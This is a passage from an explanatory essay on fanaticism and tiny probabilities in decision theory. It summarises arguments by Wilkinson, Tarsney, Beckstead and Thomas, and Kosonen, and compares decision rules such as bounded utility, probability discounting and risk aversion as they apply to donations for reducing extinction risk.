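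| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades, she dies the same night. Each trade seemed like an improvement, but she has exchanged a certain year for almost nothing.

Philosophers call this a spectrum argument, and it has two premises. One is that there is some fraction below one, such as 0.999, by which it is always worth multiplying the probability of a good if the good becomes large enough in return. The other is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The argument then runs as follows:

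1. Begin with any good, for certain.
2. By the first premise, some larger good with probability 0.999 is better.
3. By the same premise, some still larger good with probability 0.999² is better than that.
4. After n steps the probability is 0.999^n, which falls below any chosen ε if n is large enough. Reaching 10^-100 takes about 230,000 steps.
5. By transitivity, the last option is better than the first.

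That is fanaticism, and the argument for it does not rely on expected value, so giving up expected value is not enough to escape it. But a critic can deny the first premise and hold that, at some point, no prize makes up for a further loss of probability. Wilkinson concedes that this may seem less strange than fanaticism, and he relies more on his later arguments.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

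Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value uncertain options must have at least one of three unattractive features.

- **Reckless:** any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timid:** at some point, a slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
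- **Non-transitive:** each trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first.

A timid person might accept thousands of the devil's offers and then stop, but it is hard to explain why the next trade is bad when all the earlier ones were good. Beckstead and Thomas make the difficulty worse with an example about a raffle. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win starts a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it normally saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. A second modification raises the normal figure to 100,000 and lowers the figure after a failure to 998. Each modification multiplies the usual benefit by ten and saves at most one fewer life in the rare cases when the machine fails.

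After a thousand modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who still thinks this is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has to say that at least one of the modifications was not an improvement.

Giving up transitivity also leaves a person open to exploitation. If she prefers each ticket to the one before but prefers the first to the last, a trader can charge her a little for every exchange until she holds the first ticket again and has less money. The philosopher Larry Temkin has defended non-transitive views. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept them, but they think their arguments give fair reason to take such views more seriously.

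Beckstead and Thomas also show that someone may have to act recklessly even if she thinks a timid theory is probably right. Suppose she treats doubt about moral theories like any other uncertainty, and each theory she takes seriously ranks options by expected utility. Suppose also that she prefers one option to another if some of those theories favour it and none opposes it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the scale she uses for her own decisions must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If even one theory's scale has no upper limit, the sum has none either, however small that theory's weight. They point out that a reader could equally take this as a reason not to handle moral doubt this way.

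### Lives in ancient Egypt

Another of Wilkinson's arguments that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it concerns scale. Suppose a donor prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize to saving one person for certain, but doesn't prefer that chance of any prize, however large, to saving 1,000 people for certain. If both the prize and the number of people saved are multiplied by 1,000, she no longer prefers the gamble, although the odds and proportions are the same. She could avoid this by holding that no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest sure benefit. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

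Another of his arguments adapts an old objection to the view that we should maximize average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect whether the child raises or lowers the average. Most people find this absurd. The total view avoids the problem when outcomes are certain, since a happy child adds the same amount to the total whatever happened in Egypt.

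Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face the problem again under uncertainty. They might hold that large benefits matter less in a world that is already very good. The value of Egypt's history then directly affects their decisions, because it partly determines how good the world already is. They can prevent this by adopting the rule that adding the same fixed value to every possible outcome never changes which option is better.

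Even with that rule, her uncertainty about Egypt can change her choice. Suppose she can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number, and she thinks the long shot is no better. She cares about the total value of the world, which includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians, and she is very unsure how good those lives were. If her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with a spread of at least a million lives, and the long shot could save enough people, then it is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the total up to any given level, and more likely for some levels.

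To see why, pick any total as a target. One extra life makes the difference only if the rest of history falls short of the target by no more than one life, which is extremely unlikely when history is so uncertain. Winning the long shot can make the difference even if history falls short by billions of lives. Almost every decision theorist accepts that an option is better if it has a better chance of reaching every total, so she now has to prefer the long shot, even though only her beliefs about Egypt have changed.

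She may also know in advance that more knowledge would reverse her decision. In a variation, she is uncertain about the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation we know less about than Egypt. Years of study would remove the uncertainty, and she knows that whatever she discovered, she would then judge the long shot no better than the safe option. Until she has done the research, she must still prefer the long shot. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

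The objection depends on the shape of the uncertainty. A Cauchy distribution has no upper or lower limit, but a limited number of people lived in ancient Egypt. If its history had some worst possible value, the safe option would guarantee a total at least one life above that minimum. The long shot would not, so it would no longer have the better chance of reaching every total. Wilkinson grants that someone may know enough about Egypt to escape the problem, but he thinks her beliefs about Egypt should not matter at all.

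Beckstead and Thomas give a version that doesn't depend on a special curve. Suppose a group of people might exist in a distant galaxy, and we can't affect whether it does. We can either create an equally large group here in some other, very unlikely circumstance, or create a trillion times as many people here in exactly the circumstances in which the distant group exists, which are over a trillion times as likely. The second option seems obviously better. But when we count everyone, the first option gives a slightly higher chance that at least one group exists, while the second gives a slightly lower chance of a much larger population. For some numbers that fit this description, a timid person has to say that the second option is no better, though she would have no such reason if the distant galaxy were empty.

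### The same chances for everyone

Tarsney finds another argument for fanaticism more compelling than the spectrum argument, although he ultimately rejects it. It relies on Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible individual the same chances of each kind of life, including the same chance of never existing. This principle seems plausible if what matters is how things go for individuals.

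The argument also needs transitivity and two other premises. The first is that adding enough happy people to any outcome can make it better than any other given outcome. The second is that one prospect is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is better than every possible outcome of the other.

Suppose a world with 1,000 extra happy people is better than one where we save a single life. The table shows two prospects that depend on the roll of a four-sided die. Each letter stands for a different group of 1,000 possible people.

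| Roll | Spread out | Bunched together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A exists | A, B, C and D exist |
| 2 | B exists | nobody extra exists |
| 3 | C exists | nobody extra exists |
| 4 | D exists | nobody extra exists |

The spread-out prospect is certain to produce 1,000 happy people, and only their identities depend on chance, so it is better than saving one life. Each group still has a one-in-four chance of existing in the bunched prospect, so by Anteriority the two prospects are equally good. A one-in-four chance of 4,000 people is therefore better than saving one life for certain. By the same steps, with a million groups and a million equally likely results, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion people is also better than saving one life for certain, and we can add groups without limit. The argument does not depend on a total view, since it also works on some views where each additional person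 adds less value than the last.

Tarsney's main objection to Anteriority is a case he calls the Great Escape. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two starships, which would carry the same crew. The first works only if one theory of physics is true, and the second only if an equally likely rival theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe is enormous and almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while if the second is true, we are probably alone. No individual's chances depend on which ship we build. Tarsney still thinks it reasonable to choose the second, because then intelligent life will very probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true.

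Someone who agrees has a reason to reject Anteriority, since she cares about the combined result as well as each person's chances. But her choice also depends on distant civilisations that neither ship would affect, and Wilkinson finds the same kind of dependence absurd in the case of Egypt. The two cases rely on opposite intuitions, and a person can find both compelling.

Tarsney also doubts that there is any deep fact about whether a person in one possible future is the same person as someone in another. Without such facts, it makes little sense to compare an individual's chances across prospects. That conclusion is easier to accept for people who may never be born than for a patient choosing between two treatments.

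### Gambles better than every possible result

The case against fanaticism rests partly on intuition and partly on problems such as the St Petersburg game, which dates from the eighteenth century. A player flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected winnings (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. The usual answer is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, but this does not help if the prizes are lives and each life counts equally.

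Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face the problem even if they do not maximize expected value. For any prize, a fanatic thinks a half chance of some larger prize is better. She thinks a quarter chance of an even larger prize is better still, and so on. The table gives an example for someone who does maximize expected value.

| Tails comes on flip | Probability | Lives saved | Probability × lives |
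|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 64 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16,384 | 1,024 |

The number in the last column is always larger than the prize in the row above. For instance, a one-in-four chance of saving 32 lives is better than saving four for certain. The whole game is better still, because it also includes a chance at all the other prizes. The fanatic therefore prefers the game to any prize it could offer, so whatever she wins, she would rather give it up and play again.

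This preference can lead her to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another available one. Suppose there are three tickets. Ticket C is the game in the table, played with a green coin. Tickets A and B both depend on a blue coin. B pays the prize one row further down the table, and A pays the prize two rows down. If the first flip is tails, for example, B pays 32 lives and A pays 512. A pays more than B however the blue coin lands.

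1. The fanatic chooses between A and B. If she takes A, she will see how the blue coin lands and can then exchange her prize for C before anyone flips the green coin.
2. Whatever prize A pays, she will prefer C to it.
3. She can foresee this, so she knows that taking A would really leave her with C.
4. She prefers B to C, because B offers larger prizes at the same odds. She takes B.

She would have done better for certain by taking A and keeping it. Decision theorists call this a money pump, though here she loses lives instead of money. It also weakens Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument. Someone who rejects fanaticism knows that she would change her mind whatever her research revealed, and the fanatic likewise knows that she would give up A's prize whatever it turned out to be.

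A fanatic could reply that she would decide at the start to keep A and stick to that plan. Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan can bind her in this way, because when the time comes she will prefer C for reasons she still considers good, not from weakness of will. He thinks her best reply is to admit the loss but deny that it shows irrationality, since perhaps nobody can avoid every such trap when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. She could also object that no real game goes on forever. If the game had to stop after 100 flips, she would keep the largest prizes and the trap would fail. But she already believes that prizes have no upper limit, so she needs a reason to allow prizes of every size but rule out a gamble that includes them all.

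Fanatics also have trouble with infinite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build a finite utopia or spend the same resources looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably keep looking as long as they are not completely certain it is impossible, and never build the utopia. A donor today faces the same choice in Wilkinson's example of positronium research.

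In practice, pursuing an infinite prize might change our actions less than it seems, because helping humanity to survive and flourish could also be the best way to make that prize more likely. It would still change our reasons in a strange way. Beckstead and Thomas observe that the main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give us infinite value, and that avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

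### When the premises conflict

Tarsney shows that infinitely many outcomes also make the premises of the argument from Anteriority contradict one another, given the further assumption that adding enough miserable people can make any outcome worse than any other.

In one thought experiment, two prospects depend on how many flips a coin takes to land tails. A first group of people exists in both prospects, however the coin lands. In the first prospect, they have good lives if the first flip is tails and bad lives if it is heads. The second prospect reverses this, so each person has an even chance of a good life in either prospect. A second group exists only if the first flip is heads. In the first prospect, they have good lives if the second flip is tails and bad lives if it is heads, and the second prospect again reverses this. Further groups follow the same pattern, each large enough to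 outweigh all the groups before it.

Whenever the coin lands tails, the last group to exist matters most. In the first prospect, that group has good lives, so the world is better than it would have been without any of these people. In the second, the group has bad lives, so the world is worse. Every outcome of the first prospect is therefore better than every outcome of the second, so the first prospect must be better. But each individual has the same chances in both, so by Anteriority the two prospects are equally good.

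Defenders of fanaticism can restrict one of the premises to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The argument from Anteriority uses only such prospects, and many principles that hold in finite cases fail in infinite ones. Tarsney thinks the reasons for the premises don't depend on whether the number of outcomes is finite, so a conflict in either case is a sign that one of the premises rests on a mistake. He thinks the mistaken premise is Anteriority, but does not expect to convince everyone. Jeffrey Russell and Kacper Kowalczyk have found the same kind of inconsistency in related arguments for fanaticism.

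### Whether rationality settles the matter

Even if full fanaticism is irrational, it doesn't follow that a rational person must refuse to let tiny probabilities decide. That would follow only if she always had to either prefer one of two options or consider them equally good. Tarsney thinks she may instead have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot.

He also argues that a thorough rejection of fanaticism is irrational. In most real choices, neither option has a certain outcome. A grant might lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%, where the change is tiny but neither probability is. Someone who objects to acting on tiny probabilities will want a rule that covers this case too. She might always choose saving 1,000 lives for certain over changing a probability by one in a million or less, however much is at stake.

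Under that rule, she can judge every trade in a series to be an improvement and still end up where she started. Suppose the future could go in a million equally likely ways, and someone offers her a trade that saves 1,000 extra lives in every one of them but loses a billion lives in the first. The loss has a probability of one in a million, so she ignores it and accepts. The next trade does the same but puts the loss in the second future, and so on for all million. By the end, each future has gained 1,000 lives a million times and lost a billion lives once, so nothing has changed. An expected-value maximizer would have been indifferent to each trade.

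A defender of the rule can point out that the circle is a million steps long, so nobody is likely to exploit it. Lowering the threshold to one in a trillion makes the circle a trillion steps long. Tarsney accepts that this makes the problem less serious but still considers it a major drawback of the rule.

His own view is a form of permissivism, on which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. A rational person may maximize expected value over an enormous range of stakes, as long as she does not intend to do so without limit. She may also put much less weight on long shots, or leave open how far she will go. She cannot rationally adopt full fanaticism, because of the money pump, or the rule about small changes in probability, because of the circle. Her earlier choices can also limit what she may do later. If she trades one option for another when she prefers neither, she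 must not later trade the second for a slightly worse version of the first.

Tarsney calls parts of this position speculative and admits that it may permit too much. Wilkinson instead takes the difficulties as a reason to accept fanaticism. Since fanaticism is the most unpopular consequence of expected value, he thinks we may then as well accept expected value too. He counts Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek among the few others who have accepted fanatical conclusions. By contrast, Monton would ignore very small probabilities, and many economists would cap utility. Beckstead and Thomas endorse none of these solutions and regard the paradox as unresolved.

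The disagreement affects how far people are obliged to follow the argument from large numbers. If Wilkinson is right, a donor who refuses every one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving humanity, however large the future might be, is making a mistake. If Tarsney is right, donors can either refuse or accept such chances without being irrational. Tarsney thinks this freedom is much narrower in practice than in theory, because real donors are also deeply uncertain about how much value exists elsewhere in the universe.

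## Decision rules that limit the weight of small probabilities

A donor who refuses to let tiny probabilities decide what she does still needs some way of comparing uncertain options. She could put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, ignore very small probabilities, or give extra weight to bad results. To see how these rules differ, suppose she can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a future with 10^17 lives. The long shot has an expected value of

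10^-9 × 10^17 = 10^8 lives,

which is 100,000 times the value of the safe option.

### Bounded utility

Under bounded utility, every outcome gets a score that cannot exceed a fixed limit, and the best option is the one with the highest expected score. One such function of the number of lives x is

u(x) = x / (x + k).

The score rises from 0 towards 1 and reaches one half when x equals k. If k is 10^10, the two options score as follows:

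- 1,000 lives for certain: 1,000 / (1,000 + 10^10) ≈ 10^-7
- a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^17 lives: 10^-9 × almost 1 ≈ 10^-9

The safe option scores 100 times as high as the risky one. A bigger future would not change this, because a one-in-a-billion chance can never score more than 10^-9, which is about the score for saving ten lives for certain. A mugger therefore gains almost nothing by raising an offer that is already huge. But a programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a thousand would score about 10^-3, as much as saving ten million lives for certain.

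Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded. But the axioms do not fix the bound, and the choice between the two options depends on it. If k is 10^12, the two options score about the same. If k is 10^20, the long shot is again about 100,000 times better. A donor could set k by working backwards from a choice she feels sure about. If she would give up at most 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of any future, however large, k must be about 10^9. But she cannot then use k to justify her judgement about long shots, because she chose k to fit it.

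Near the ceiling, additional lives add little to the score. With k at 10^10, saving 10^13 lives for certain scores slightly more than 0.999, so the donor must prefer it to a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number. Kosonen repeats an example from Beckstead and Thomas that compares two gambles on a coin toss. The first creates a great many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates vastly more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If both numbers of lives score close to the ceiling, the possible extra headache can matter more than all the extra lives.

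The same thing happens if the world already contains a great deal of value. Suppose x counts everyone who has ever lived, and there is a 90% chance that 10^16 people have lived somewhere in the universe and a 10% chance that hardly anyone has. The donor can choose an action that saves a trillion lives if the larger number is right, or one that saves 1,000 lives if the smaller number is right. The second action raises her expected score about a hundred times as much as the first, although it has only a 10% chance of saving anyone.

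She could avoid this by scoring only the lives she adds herself. But the value of a rescue would then depend on how many people shared the work. One person who saved 10^13 lives would score 0.999, while a thousand people who saved 10^10 each would score 0.5 apiece, or 500 in total.

A defender can say that the ceiling describes how much risk we should take, not how much a life is worth. Kosonen answers that if we count every life equally but bound utility, we will sometimes choose options that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose 20 billion people are dying. One treatment has a 51% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. Another is certain to save half of them, chosen by lottery. With k at 10^10, the first scores 0.51 × 2/3 = 0.34 and the second scores 0.5, so the donor must choose the second, although it lowers everyone's chance of survival from 51% to 50%.

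### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, an eighteenth-century mathematician, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero to solve the St Petersburg paradox. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rational people may ignore such probabilities, and Monton argued in 2019 that rational people should do so.

In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the donor sets aside every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and maximizes expected value. Kosonen lists three proposed thresholds:

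- **One in 10,000:** the naturalist Buffon chose the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore.
- **One in 144,768:** the mathematician Condorcet chose the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's.
- **About one in two quadrillion:** Monton is willing to ignore the chance that a fair coin will land tails fifty times in a row.

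A donor who uses Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold ignores the one-in-a-billion chance and saves the 1,000 lives. Monton's threshold is low enough that the donor would still give that chance its full weight and choose the long shot, which has 100,000 times the expected value.

Any exact threshold also seems to be in the wrong place. A large enough prize outweighs any sure good if its probability is just above the threshold, but is worth nothing if its probability is just below. Monton replies that each person may choose a threshold, within reason, and others add that the threshold could be vague. Kosonen thinks a personal threshold is more plausible for someone's private choices than for judging which option is morally better.

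Naive discounting also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the risk of existential catastrophe this century is one in six, the average risk per hour is about one in five million, which is below both of the older thresholds. Someone who treated a catastrophe in each hour as a separate outcome could therefore ignore the entire risk. Grouping outcomes by their value does not solve this problem, because extinction on 15 February differs very slightly in value from extinction on 16 February. Kosonen considers it absurd to ignore a high total risk for this reason.

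### Trimming the tails

Tail discounting trims a little probability from the worst and best ends of the ranked list of outcomes, then calculates the expected value of the rest. This avoids the division problem, because splitting an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change its place in the list. Pruss (2022) defends a similar procedure. In the simple choice above, trimming a probability of one in a million from each end removes the 10^17 lives altogether, so the donor chooses the safe option.

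Real work on extinction risk has a different structure. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and a grant lowers it by one in a billion. With or without the grant, extinction and survival both have large probabilities. Trimming one in a million from each end of the distribution of outcomes leaves the probability of extinction just under 10%, and the grant still lowers it by almost exactly one in a billion. With 10^17 lives at stake, the grant is worth about 10^8 lives.

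Kosonen argues that even if extinction were very improbable, it would probably not be at either end of the list. She thinks there is a non-negligible chance that the future will contain enough suffering to be worse than extinction, and also a non-negligible chance that it will be very good. Trimming mostly affects extreme futures, such as those with trillions of simulated minds around every star, if the donor thinks them unlikely enough.

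Kosonen also asks whether the future would still be large enough for reducing extinction risk to do more good than bed nets if we left out space settlement and digital minds. She assumes that $10,000 spent on bed nets saves 2.5 lives, that the population stays at 11 billion and that people live for 80 years. The table shows how long humanity would have to last, on average, for the same money to do more good if spent on reducing extinction risk. The risk differences are based on estimates by Greaves and MacAskill.

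| Use of $10,000 | Cut in extinction risk | Expected survival needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 600 million years |

An expected survival of 265 years is compatible with an extinction risk of about 0.38% a year, or roughly 31% a century. If the estimate for AI safety is right, ignoring improbable futures therefore only slightly weakens the case for AI safety. The estimate for asteroids is much more vulnerable to ignoring such futures.

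### Ignoring small differences

Someone who objects to a one-in-a-billion grant needs a rule that ignores small changes in probability. Kosonen describes one that divides the possibilities into three:

1. An AI catastrophe happens whatever the donor does.
2. It happens only if she does not give.
3. It does not happen whatever she does.

If the second possibility has a probability of one in 10 billion, she ignores it. Giving to AI safety is then no better than doing nothing, so she gives to bed nets. But it is hard to justify dividing the possibilities this way. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and if she listed each separately, she might ignore every one of them and so ignore a large total chance of making a difference.

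Yoaav Isaacs, Pietro Cibinel and Kosonen have all criticised ignoring small probabilities. A common complaint is that it can violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every case and better in some. In the simplest case, a donor who ignores small probabilities sees no difference between having nothing and having a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize. She could fix this by using the small probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen gives other cases where ties are not the problem.

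In one case, two space programmes might let humanity survive beyond the billion years it could have on Earth. The table shows the survival time in billions of years.

| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| D | 95% | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is never worse and is better if B happens. Now suppose, for simplicity, that the donor ignores any result with a probability of 2% or less. Under Programme 1, five billion years has a probability of 2%, so she ignores events B and C. Under Programme 2 it has a probability of 1%, so she ignores only C. After scaling up the remaining probabilities, she values the programmes at

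- Programme 1: (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.98 ≈ 1.03
- Programme 2: (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 0.99 ≈ 1.04

and chooses Programme 2. Monton's reply is to add dominance as a separate rule. He also argues that expected utility theory violates dominance when a possible event has zero probability, so such violations should not count specially against his view.

Tail discounting satisfies dominance but is open to a money pump. Kosonen gives an example about a related rule, under which we disregard whatever we know will not happen. Ticket A pays a huge prize for guessing all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose the chances are one in 100 million for A and one in 100,000 for B, and someone ignores anything below one in a million. She values B and considers A worthless. But if she learns that she has guessed five numbers, her chance of having all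 seven rises to one in a thousand, and she will exchange B for A. She foresees this and pays now to prevent the exchange, although she could keep B for free by refusing the exchange later. Fanatics face a similar problem, so the money pump does not show that ignoring small probabilities is the worse view.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

Risk aversion can make reducing extinction risk look better to a donor who wants to avoid a terrible future, and worse to one who wants to avoid wasting her money or doing harm.

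The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the square of that probability, for example, a 50% chance of an improvement counts for a quarter of its value.

A donor who is averse to terrible futures applies this to the world as a whole. With a 10% risk of extinction and 10^17 lives at stake, she values the future at 0.9² × 10^17. Lowering the risk by one in a billion adds

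((0.9 + 10^-9)² − 0.9²) × 10^17 ≈ 1.8 × 10^8 lives,

almost twice its ordinary expected value. Saving 1,000 people for certain still adds only 1,000. (If extinction were more likely than not, the same weights would lower the value of reducing the risk, because survival would then be the unlikely good outcome.)

A donor who is averse to making no difference applies the weights to the effect of her own gift. Her one-in-a-billion chance is now worth

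(10^-9)² × 10^17 = 0.1 lives,

so she saves the 1,000 people. This attitude does not rule out fanaticism, since a future of more than 10^21 lives would still change her mind. But it makes her extremely sensitive to possible harm. Suppose the grant also has a one-in-10-billion chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise happen. Its ordinary expected value is still positive, at 9 × 10^7 lives. Under her rule, the possible harm counts about double while the possible benefit almost vanishes, and the grant is worth about minus 20 million lives.

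In 2023, Laura Duffy compared several causes under these attitudes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She modelled two kinds of project on existential risk. A "risky" project has the higher expected value but is more likely to achieve nothing or to backfire, while a "conservative" one is more likely to help a little. For each, she considered benefits lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

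The table gives some of her results as powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to uncertain probabilities |
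|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting benefits | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, long-lasting benefits | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the model, a moderate aversion to making no difference gives every existential risk project a negative value. A donor with no risk aversion would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving ten for certain if the chance were above 1%. Under the model, a donor who requires at least 3% should not fund any of these projects.

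In Duffy's model, the long-lasting projects still rank first under aversion to the worst outcomes, but their lead over bed nets does not grow. For the risky project, the lead falls from a factor of about 10,000 to about 1,000. In the simple calculation above, aversion to extinction nearly doubled the value of preventing it, but that result does not carry over to Duffy's more complicated model, which also counts the possible suffering of hens and shrimp among the bad outcomes.

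Duffy also modelled a donor who values lowering the probability of catastrophe, whether or not her gift turns out to be decisive. If she is strongly averse to ambiguity, meaning that she is extra cautious when the probabilities themselves are uncertain, the risky long-lasting project falls to −5 for her, while the conservative one stays at 4. She should therefore prefer work that is unlikely to backfire, but she need not abandon work on existential risk.

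Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and she treats the results as conditional on them. She also considers only small donations at one point in time. Rethink Priorities still plans to calculate expected values, which it thinks usually give the same answer as rounding small probabilities down. It will also use risk-weighted rules to find options that do well under several theories. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that aversion to either risk or ambiguity can give a donor good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

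### Ten thousand small contributions

Suppose 10,000 people can each either lower the risk of extinction by 10^-7 or save 1,000 lives for certain. If each person ignores any change in probability smaller than one in a million, they all choose the certain option and save ten million lives. But together they could have lowered the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, which each of them would consider far too large a reduction to ignore.

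Aversion to making no difference leads to the same conflict. If we square the probabilities, each person's contribution is worth 10^-14 × 10^17 = 1,000 lives, or ten million for all 10,000 people. The group's contribution is worth 10^-6 × 10^17 = 100 billion lives. It seems strange that the same work is worth 10,000 times as much when we evaluate it as a whole, since the people whose lives depend on it have no reason to care how many people contributed.

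Kosonen illustrates the problem with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Many defence systems could each try to stop it at a small cost. Each would have only a tiny chance of success, but if enough of them try, one will almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities must consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She suggests that each person could lower the threshold below which she ignores probabilities until such conflicts disappear, or that everyone could evaluate all their choices together.

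The same question arises for one person over time. Wearing a seat belt on a single journey might have a one-in-10-million chance of saving someone's life, but over 50,000 journeys the chance is about one in 200. Pruss applies his trimming to whole policies instead of single decisions, and Smith and Monton say a person should evaluate similar choices together. Grouping choices helps with seat belts but not with the 10,000 people, because the figure of 10^-7 may already cover someone's entire career.

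Applying a threshold to each person's risk of harm also gives bad results. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person in the crowd enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit. If we ignore that chance, the shot counts as better for everyone, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

Considering the group does not mean paying the mugger. Even if a huge number of people each met him, the chance that any of them received the prize would still be tiny, because it depends for all of them on whether he has magical powers. The asteroid defences are different because their chances are independent and add up.

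It is less clear why an individual should care about the group's chances. Kosonen considers several answers:

- Groups have reasons to act, and their members have reasons to do their part.
- A person can help to cause a result even if it would have happened without her.
- People should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them.
- A person's choice may be evidence of what similar people will choose, which matters on some theories of rational choice.

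A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's argument, finds none of these fully convincing for a utilitarian. A utilitarian compares the results of the options she actually has. If she cannot influence the other 9,999 people, the chance that all 10,000 could produce together is not the result of any of her options.

The group also needs a boundary. Kosonen asks whether it includes children, animals, aliens or AI systems. If it includes only people alive now, they may come into the same kind of conflict with later generations. If it includes everyone, a person's duty may depend on whether strangers in a distant galaxy face a similar choice. The boundary matters even for ordinary budgets. Greaves and MacAskill estimate a probability of one in 100,000 for $1 billion of AI safety spending, which Kosonen considers non-negligible. That probability is just above Condorcet's threshold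 but well below Buffon's, so someone who followed Buffon would count the spending only if it were part of a group's spending of more than $10 billion.

Kosonen thinks her argument succeeds whether or not we accept the group's point of view. If we accept it, the chance of preventing extinction is large enough to count. If we reject it, ignoring small probabilities leads to disasters like the asteroid, which makes ignoring them implausible. This is a strong reply to someone who dismisses AI safety only because one person's effect is tiny. It does not work against a donor who bounds utility, because such a donor never rounds a small probability down to zero. This donor gives 10,000 chances of 10^-7 the same total weight as one chance of 10^-3, and may still judge that saving lives for certain is worth more.

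### A programme, a career and a mugger

The table shows how many lives saved for certain would be as good as each long shot. It assumes that 10^17 lives are at stake, that the baseline risk is 10% and that neither the programme nor the career could backfire. The thresholds are one in a million, and both kinds of risk aversion square the probabilities. For comparison, $1 million given to health charities would save about 290 lives.

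| Rule | Public programme that lowers the risk by 10^-3 | Career that lowers it by 10^-7 | Mugger with a 10^-20 chance of delivering any prize he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10^14 | 10^10 | No limit |
| Bounded utility, k = 10^10 | 10^7 | 1,000 | At most 10^-10 |
| Trimming the tails | 10^14 | 10^10 | 0 |
| Ignoring small differences, judged one person or agency at a time | 10^14 | 0 | 0 |
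| Ignoring small differences, judged for the whole group | 10^14 | 10^10, if 10,000 people do similar work | 0 |
| Aversion to the worst outcomes | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^10 | No limit |
| Aversion to making no difference | 10^11 | 1,000 | No limit |

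## Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Donors who follow different decision rules can disagree about a long shot when they consider it on its own. Tarsney argues that they will often have to agree once they account for how little they know about the value of everything else, from the lives of extinct animals to any life in other galaxies. Donors cannot affect that value, but it adds the same uncertainty to all their options, which can make the long shot more likely than the safe option to reach any given total value.

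### Stochastic dominance

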